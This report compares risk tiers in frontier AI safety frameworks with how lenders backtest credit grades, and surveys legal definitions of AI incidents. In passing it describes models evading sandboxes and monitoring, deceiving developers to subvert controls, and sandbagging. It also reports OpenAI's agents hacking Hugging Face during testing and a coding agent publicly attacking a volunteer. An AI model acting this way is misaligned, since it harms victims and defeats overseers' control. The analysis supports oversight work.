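# Backtesting the Risk Tiers of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

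## Risk tiers for AI models and grades for borrowers

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy that sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will look for dangerous abilities in those models and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Some developers use their policy to place each model in one of a few ordered risk tiers. Higher tiers require stronger safeguards.

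Placing a model in a tier means making a judgement about harm that has not happened yet. Lenders have made similar judgements for more than a century. They grade borrowers by how likely each one is to default, and later compare the grades with the defaults that followed, which is called a backtest. To tell whether AI tiers would pass a backtest, we first need to know how a developer assigns a tier and how a lender checks a grade.

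### How OpenAI arrives at a cyber tier

OpenAI has two frameworks with tiers for cyberattacks, and the tiers are much the same in both. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy for the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how the company meets its legal duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

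The work starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm and through whose actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, an area must offer a plausible path to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must either happen suddenly or be impossible to remedy. In cybersecurity, the main worry is that attackers will automate the kinds of attack they already carry out and launch many more of them. OpenAI also worries that a model with strong cyber abilities that can act alone for long stretches might get past its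 sandboxes and monitoring, and that it could then lose track of every other risk.

OpenAI derives thresholds from the threat model. These are the conditions that separate one tier from the next. The Preparedness Framework has two named tiers, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the older labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework has three numbered tiers for cyber offence, and the upper two closely follow the wording of High and Critical.

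| Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| (no named tier) | Tier 1 | Gives help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and perhaps "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that rely on known methods |
| High | Tier 2 | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by finding and using "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" in the same way. Tier 2 also mentions "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
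| Critical | Tier 3 | With tools, finds and builds working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human stepping in; or devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from nothing more than a broad goal |

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or technique that uses it. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A "hardened" system is one whose owners have worked to defend it. Roughly, a High model lets attackers do much more of what they already do, while a Critical model could break into well-defended systems on its own, or invent a new kind of attack and run it from start to finish. OpenAI describes the numbered tiers as an attempt to quantify capabilities, but the descriptions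 contain no numbers, and whoever applies them must decide what words like "reasonably" and "many" mean.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI counts as a severe harm any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The dollar threshold is at most a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. The two policies use almost the same description of a model, even though they define the harm they are meant to prevent very differently.

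No test can show directly that a model meets one of these descriptions, so OpenAI relies on evaluation proxies. These are scores on automated tests, fixed in advance, that suggest the model may have reached the tier. OpenAI calls them "indicative thresholds" and runs the tests before deployment. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, using its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to draw the ability out. A poor score on some tests helps to rule a tier out, but OpenAI warns that a good score does not establish that the model has reached it. Where the automated tests leave doubt, the company can turn to what it calls deep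 dives, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or evaluations by outside organisations.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, then receives the scores in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI calls this a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, so no score determines the tier by itself. The group makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. The leadership makes the final decision, may act without the group, and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

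OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model had done so. This practice, precautionary assignment, matters for any later check because a High rating may reflect either a demonstrated ability or a doubt that the testers could not resolve.

The tier determines the safeguards. At High, OpenAI requires security controls to prevent theft of the model, and protection against misuse before outsiders get access. That protection can include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask for, and limiting some abilities to customers whose identity the company has checked. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group then considers the residual risk, which remains with the safeguards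 in place, and advises on whether to deploy. At Critical, the duties begin while the model is still in development, and under the 2025 text, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

OpenAI may soon change some of this. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Astra became the first model to receive that rating.

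### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two leading American developers start from threat models as well, but they build less of a scale on top of them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and one for help with new ones. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth concerns the automation of research, above all AI research.

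Earlier versions of the policy used numbered AI Safety Levels, which came close to OpenAI's tiers. Anthropic has moved away from them, saying that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now relies on written argument, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that sets out, for each threat, what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk is left. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. An outsider who wanted to grade Anthropic's past judgements would therefore have mostly prose to work with. The research threshold is an exception because it includes figures. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that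 plausibly include automated research.

The policy already requires Anthropic to revisit some past risk decisions. In each Risk Report, the company must review certain earlier decisions to use new models internally and discuss whether they still seem reasonable given what it has learned since. It does this review itself, without counting outcomes.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses the Critical Capability Level as its unit, defined as the smallest set of abilities with which a model could lead to severe harm if nobody tried to prevent it. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover significant but not severe harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted five critical levels and two tracked ones, and found that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September.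 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, contains assessments against both kinds of level.

Google's framework has a single critical level for cyber and no tracked level. According to Rijo's summary, a model reaches the critical level when it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that reaches a lower "alert threshold" may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This report uses OpenAI's tiers as the running example mainly because OpenAI has an ordered scale for cyber, while Google has only one level and an alert threshold, and Anthropic has no level.

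Google DeepMind is the most explicit of the three about the order of the steps. It first assesses inherent risk, the risk a model would pose without safeguards. It then applies the safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. For misuse, it may consider how often related events have happened and how bad they were. Past outcomes can therefore already inform new decisions, but Google does not use them to test earlier ones.

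### What a credit grade is and how lenders test it

A credit grade is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies, the largest of which are S&P Global, Moody's and Fitch, publish grades for companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, grades run from AAA, the best, down through BBB and B to D, which marks a borrower already in default. Banks also grade the firms and households they lend to, but usually don't publish the grades. Agencies and banks use much the same information: how much the borrower earns and owes, how steady the income is, and how similar borrowers have fared.

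Rating agencies present their letter grades mainly as a ranking of borrowers from safest to riskiest. Banks commonly also assign each grade a probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower in that grade will fail to pay within a stated period, usually a year. A bank can then check the PD against actual defaults. If a one-year PD of 1% is accurate, about one in a hundred borrowers in that grade should default in the coming year.

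The check itself is simple. On 1 January the bank writes down every borrower's grade and leaves that list alone. It waits until 31 December, then counts how many borrowers from each grade on the January list defaulted, and divides by the number who started the year in that grade. Leaving the list alone is essential. A bank that moved a borrower to its worst grade in November, a week before the bankruptcy, would otherwise get credit for having seen it coming. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

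| Grade on 1 January | Borrowers | Stated PD | Defaults expected | Defaults by 31 December | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.2% | 4 | 3 | 0.15% |
| B | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 14 | 1.4% |
| C | 400 | 5% | 20 | 31 | 7.75% |

The table answers two separate questions. Discrimination is how well the grades rank the borrowers, so that those with worse grades default more often. Calibration is how closely the observed frequency of default in a grade matches the frequency stated for it. The invented bank does well on discrimination, since the default rate climbs steeply from A to C. Its calibration is shakier. Fourteen defaults in grade B where it expected ten could easily be bad luck. Thirty-one in grade C where it expected twenty is about two and a half standard deviations too many if borrowers default independently of one another, and the bank should suspect that its 5% was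 too low. (Borrowers do not default independently, because a recession hits many of them at once, so a careful bank would want to see several years before changing the number.)

A forecast can be perfect on one of these qualities and poor on the other. Suppose it rains in a town on three days in ten. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because the forecast never helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster announces 20% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one. This forecaster has perfect discrimination, and anyone who learns the pattern can tell which days will be wet. But the calibration is terrible, because it rains on all of the 20% days and none of the 10% days.

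### Which parts carry over

The first step of the lender's procedure looks easy to copy. OpenAI's tiers are ordered, and OpenAI commits to publishing its results and reasoning for major deployments, so an outsider can record which model was in which tier on a given date and leave that record unchanged.

Risk tiers otherwise differ from borrower grades. A bank may have a thousand borrowers in one grade, whereas a developer has only a handful of models. Lenders have working definitions of default, down to the number of days a payment may be late, but there is no such convention for harm from an AI model. OpenAI's cyber tiers don't give a percentage chance of harm or a period over which to measure it, so it is unclear what number to test them against. A developer that rates a model High also takes on a duty to prevent the harm it has warned of, whereas a bank that gives a firm a poor grade does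 not usually try to keep that firm solvent.

Any of these differences might invalidate the comparison, or might only mean that the test needs a different form. For example, we may be able to test whether the tiers rank models correctly by risk even if we cannot test how often harm occurs in each tier, and lesser incidents may be common enough to count even if catastrophes are not. Which parts of the lender's test still work for AI models?

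## What a tier claims about a model

A bank that states a probability of default has made a prediction, but it is less clear what a developer claims when it rates a model High. The rating could mean that the model has a certain capability. It could be a claim about inherent risk, that the model would cause more harm if released without safeguards. Or it could be a claim about residual risk, that the model causes more harm as actually released, with safeguards in place. Different observations would count against each claim, so anyone who runs a backtest has to choose which one to test.

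### Capability, inherent risk and residual risk

OpenAI's tiers, read literally, are claims about capability. A table in its Preparedness Framework lists the capability that defines each tier in one column and the associated risk in another. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. That is true or false on the day of the rating, whether or not anyone ever misuses the model. A well-run experiment in which novices using the model with its refusals removed did no better than novices with only the 2021 tools would be evidence against a High rating. One convincing demonstration of the ability would be enough to refute a rating below High. Proving that a tier was too low is easier than proving that it was too high, because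 test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do. A lack of attacks is weak evidence either way, since perhaps nobody has tried.

The neighbouring column of OpenAI's table, on inherent risk, lists a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known agents for High capability in biology. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, also links capability to risk. It defines a threshold as a level of capability that signals a meaningful increase in risk if the model stays under its existing safeguards. But a model could have the capability and still add little risk, for instance if terrorists' main obstacle is getting materials, or if very few people want to attempt such an attack.

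The best evidence against a claim of inherent risk would come from an equally capable model that circulated for years without safeguards while attacks became no more frequent. OpenAI has a clause for a similar situation, which lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI's requirements remain stricter than the competitor's. Such a release would be bad for safety, but it would also be the nearest thing to a direct test of inherent risk. OpenAI's own models can't easily provide such a test, because a High rating triggers safeguards that may prevent the harm.

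OpenAI assesses residual risk in a separate Safeguards Report, and it deploys a High model only once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A deployed High model therefore comes with a claim that it will *not* do much severe harm. Evidence against that claim would include severe harm caused by the model, or the discovery that a safeguard had not been working, even if nobody had been hurt.

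Anthropic's Risk Reports assess residual risk, which the company calls "remaining absolute risk". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the report, Anthropic raised its risk grade for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that should block dangerous requests. The change did not depend on any new ability in the models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, also raised its grade for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

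A probability of default (PD) is most like a residual-risk grade, since a bank grades a firm as it operates, with its cash reserves and insurance in place. Incidents also involve models as deployed, with their safeguards in place. If a High model has fewer incidents than a model in a lower tier, we can't tell from the count alone whether the developer overrated it or its safeguards are excellent.

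### No probability and no time horizon

Whichever reading we choose, OpenAI's tiers lack the percentage and time period that a bank's probability of default (PD) has. OpenAI describes High capabilities as ones that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical capabilities as ones that present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". These descriptions use "significantly" and "meaningful" instead of a percentage.

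OpenAI may well have figures that it does not publish. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It also considers probability when deciding whether to accept a residual risk. The tier descriptions include none of these estimates. A regulator could ask for them, but an outsider has to run a backtest without them.

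A few thresholds contain numbers or dates, but these don't indicate how likely a disaster is or when to expect one. One way for a model to reach Critical in AI self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. These numbers make the capability easier to check. Dates also set the baseline for some comparisons. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, whereas Anthropic's tests in May 2025 used the tools of 2023. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, because the 2023 tools were better.

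If a rating doesn't specify a time period, nobody can show that its prediction of harm was wrong, because the attack could still come later. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports could partly solve this if each rating applied until the next report. The ratings would still need numerical probabilities, because one reader may take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred while another takes it to mean one in a hundred thousand, and six months without an attack would be consistent with both.

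### Two ratings made without proof

The hardest ratings to backtest are precautionary assignments. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such assignments in 2025.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which was released under ASL-2. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at the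 consulting firm Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 42% and the group with Opus 4 63%. Anthropic calls the ratio of a group's score to the control group's score the uplift.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in weapons planning | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
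| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. It passed the upper line on one virology task but fell far short on the weapons questions. Its uplift was in the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, and every participant's plan had critical failures, yet Anthropic judged the result too close to the line to rule the threshold out. That seems reasonable for such small groups. The control group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points, and if the true figure had been 20%, the uplift would have been above 3×. It is less obvious why Anthropic ruled the threshold out for Sonnet 4, since both its virology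 scores also fell between the two lines. Anthropic relied partly on Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4.

Doubt about the test results was only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided after its previous launch to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and to start improving the protections in practice. So the ASL-3 label on Opus 4 reflects an engineering plan as well as a judgement about the model. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

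OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it High in biology but acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and that a series of small improvements could move a model past it even if no single one looked important.

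The measured gain in capability was small. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, and AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, found the agent's performance similar to that of models such as OpenAI's o3. When the biosecurity group SecureBio posed ten very hard questions that required extensive literature searches, the agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biased the comparison towards the agent. Seven outside experts thought the agent could help users considerably, especially those with laboratory experience, though it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

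An OpenAI researcher, quoted by Fortune (2025), called it "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive mitigations, with or without proof. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies call for. OpenAI then gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same stated reason. By December 2025 it was planning as though every new model might reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. This may be good safety policy, but it means the High tier contains models rated on quite different evidence.

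### Can "cannot be ruled out" be wrong?

A sceptic could argue that no backtest will ever catch a mistake in a precautionary rating:

1. A precautionary High claims only that, on the day of the rating, the developer's evidence did not rule the capability out.
2. Later research may show that the model had the capability, or that it lacked it.
3. Either discovery is compatible with the evidence having left the question open on that day.
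4. Harm, or the absence of harm, bears on the rating only through what it reveals about the capability.
5. Therefore no later discovery or event can show that the rating was wrong.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. A reviewer could still recheck the original test results and find that they did rule the capability out, which would mean the developer had misread its own evidence. But that would be an audit of the developer's reasoning, and it would not require data on outcomes.

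The first premise is weak because of the word "only". A developer that puts a model in High also declines to put it in Critical. Anthropic's policy required it to confirm that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, and it reported that it could confidently rule out that need. The ASL-4 threshold concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, so if somebody later showed that Opus 4 could provide such help, Anthropic would have been wrong. OpenAI had outside experts probe whether ChatGPT agent could help design new biological threats, and the experts rated none of the sessions Critical. Understood this way, a precautionary tier is an upper bound. The developer claims that the model's capability is no greater than the tier describes, but leaves open how far below the bound it lies.

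Upper bounds can be tested. If a courier promises delivery within ten days and parcels often take twelve, the bound is too low. If every parcel arrives the next day, the courier has kept the promise, but the bound is so high that customers plan around a delay that never comes. To test AI tiers, we need to measure both how often models turn out to exceed their tier and how often later evidence shows that a precautionary rating was unnecessary. A developer that rated every model Critical would never see one exceed its tier, so we could tell that its ratings were uninformative only by counting the unnecessary ones.

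Suppose a developer gives ten models a precautionary High rating. Later research shows that one was Critical, four met the description of High, and two never reached it. The other three remain unresolved. At least one of the ten ratings was therefore too low, and between two and five were unnecessary. Leaving out the unresolved cases, or counting them as correct, would make the record look more certain than it is.

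The reply to the sceptic is right in principle, but so far there is very little to count, and I expect many cases to stay unresolved. Anthropic's May 2025 policy warned that there might be a long period in which the company could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests but this did not establish that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived before such studies finished. Developers have little commercial reason to keep studying a model they have replaced. They also have not said how often they would accept a model exceeding its tier, so there is no target to compare even a complete count with.

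Ratings below a threshold are the most open to refutation. If a developer moves every doubtful model up a tier, leaving a model where it is means claiming that there is no serious doubt about it. Anthropic made that claim about Sonnet 4, and showing that the model could significantly help a novice build a weapon would refute it. Such claims are getting harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which is part of what crossing the threshold would have required.

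### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All of these tiers concern what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. A model's propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked, is a separate matter. To estimate risk, we would want to know about both. Most locksmiths can open a front door but very few are burglars, so an estimate of the burglary risk they pose should consider their honesty as well as their skill.

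OpenAI's tests for a tier deliberately leave most of this out by using a version of the model that almost never refuses. Other parts of the framework do consider propensity. OpenAI studies "ability and propensity" together for some problems, including sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use, and attempts by a model to undermine its own safeguards. It also counts good tendencies as a form of protection. For example, it accepts as one argument for a model's safety that the model consistently applies human values in new situations and shows very few signs of deception. Good behavior therefore lowers a model's residual risk but doesn't change its capability tier.

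In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) considered the model's capabilities, behavioural traits and the safeguards around it, and concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous actions was "very low, but not completely negligible". A later incident could show which of the three Anthropic had misjudged.

For OpenAI's cyber tiers, this affects which incidents belong in a backtest. If a criminal uses a model to break into a company, the break-in is evidence about the capability that the tier describes. If a model breaks into a company while doing an unrelated task, the break-in is evidence of that capability and also of a tendency that the tier doesn't cover. Evaluators have since measured such tendencies in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A model with worse tendencies could easily cause more of these break-ins than a better-behaved model in a higher tier, even if both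 models were assigned to the correct tiers.

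## What would count as a failure: incidents and exposure

A bank can backtest its credit grades with little dispute over what to count, because it has a working definition of default and a fixed list of borrowers. Backtesting AI risk tiers first requires deciding what counts as an incident and which model each incident belongs to. It also requires knowing each model's exposure, the amount of use or time over which incidents could have occurred.

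### Legal definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
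- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or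 supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

SB 53's protections for employees who raise concerns use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers a theft of model weights that leads only to property loss. Such a theft could therefore count as a critical safety incident under those protections without being one the company has to report.

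New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. One difference is that a model's escape from control counts towards catastrophic risk only if it demonstrates that such risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois has adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

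The European Union sets a much lower bar. Its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to comply. It relies on the Act's definition, under which an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

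- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | EU code of practice |
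|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same as California | Signatories that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
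| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to police or a public safety agency | No separate deadline |
| What comes out | Anonymized, aggregated yearly report to the governor and legislature from 2027 | Anonymized, aggregated report to the governor and legislature from January 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports; confidentiality rules apply |

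Outsiders can't do much with these incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center collects them through a confidential channel. The California form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, but it doesn't have to name the model. European reports are far more useful because they must identify the model, describe the chain of events and, in the final version, analyse the root cause, but only regulators will see them.

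The American bar is also very high. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026, Mission Local) reports that a state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold". Three of SB 53's four incident categories require actual harm to people or an enormous financial loss. The fourth requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena doubt the hack demonstrated. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A backtest that used California's definition would have almost nothing to count, and a developer could have a year of serious incidents and still have a clean record.

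### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Regulators similarly need to know whether their definitions catch the events they care about. Gomez, Harré and colleagues tested this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (April 2026). They reduced 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI law and fields such as public health and finance, to eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response.

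The criteria form a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a causal factor and whether the incident falls within scope. The assessor immediately escalates any incident involving help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or the developer's loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Otherwise, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if so, assesses the whole cluster together. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of harm (on a scale where Level 4 is severe and Level 5 catastrophic), spread across borders, irreversible damage abroad, and near misses. The assessor classifies each incident as "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

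The researchers ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart, using the evidence available at different points in time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

The method worked well for sudden, severe events where AI's role was easy to trace, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. It worked less well when harm built up from many small events. According to OpenAI, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody can say for each conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The harm also has no clear start or end and affects people everywhere, so a trigger based on cross-border spread would always be active. Gomez and colleagues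 suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of such harm, as banks do with fraud losses.

The three discarded cases should not all count as "no failure" in a backtest. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That case is unresolved, and later evidence could show that it was an incident. Another involved OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The researchers treated AI as a missed chance to detect the attack, not as a cause of it.

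Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail, and the researchers chose them to cover different kinds of risk. They also acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgements. Still, the study shows how much a total depends on what counts as one incident. The researchers treat a group of Russian influence operations as one incident, although the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has four entries for it. The study also counts one of those entries as a separate incident.

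### One episode under several definitions

Another of the ten incidents shows how much a count can depend on what is treated as one incident. Thousands of people, acting separately, used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real people, including minors, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, which would be roughly 160,000 if that rate held for a full day.

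| Definition | Reasoning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No known deaths, bodily injuries or billion-dollar loss, and no deception of the developer | 0 |
| EU serious incident | Probable breach of fundamental-rights duties, perhaps separately for each victim; similar incidents can share a report | 1 report, possibly thousands of incidents |
| Gomez and colleagues, each image alone | Severity 2 or 3, below the line for escalation | 0 |
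| Gomez and colleagues, images grouped by cause | Escalated as one cluster | 1 |
| AI Incident Database | One entry | 1 |

Even the escalation is less certain than it looks. Gomez and colleagues put the grouped images at severity 4 to 5 in one passage, but in another they report that the episode did not reach Level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, because the scale does not capture distress or loss of dignity well. The episode reached Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding these up.

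The espionage campaign falls under the European deadline for serious cyber breaches, but it might not count under California's SB 53, even if it had caused $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack only counts under that law if it happens without meaningful human oversight. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Claude carried out most of the operations autonomously, but humans gave it direction and oversight. Whether the campaign counts would depend on whether that oversight was meaningful.

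For a backtest of cyber tiers, a better definition of an incident is a recorded event in which a model caused, or materially contributed to, harm or unauthorized access. This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and includes break-ins whose damage is hard to price. The harm should also be the kind the tier covers. The Grok images, for example, were harmful but provide no evidence about whether Grok's hacking ability was rated correctly.

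A low threshold brings in trivial events, so each incident also needs a severity grade. The EU's digital resilience rules for financial firms offer a model. Their thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, an outage of over 24 hours and a cost above €100,000, according to Gomez and colleagues. All are far below California's threshold, and a firm can measure them.

### Which model was responsible?

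An AI incident can be harder to attribute than a loan default, because it may involve several models or one that nobody can identify. In one of the ten cases, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Neither the agent's operator nor the underlying model is known.

Even the developer may not realize at first that its model was involved. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If a developer needs days to recognize an attack by its own agents, the victim of an ordinary criminal is unlikely to find out which model wrote the malicious code.

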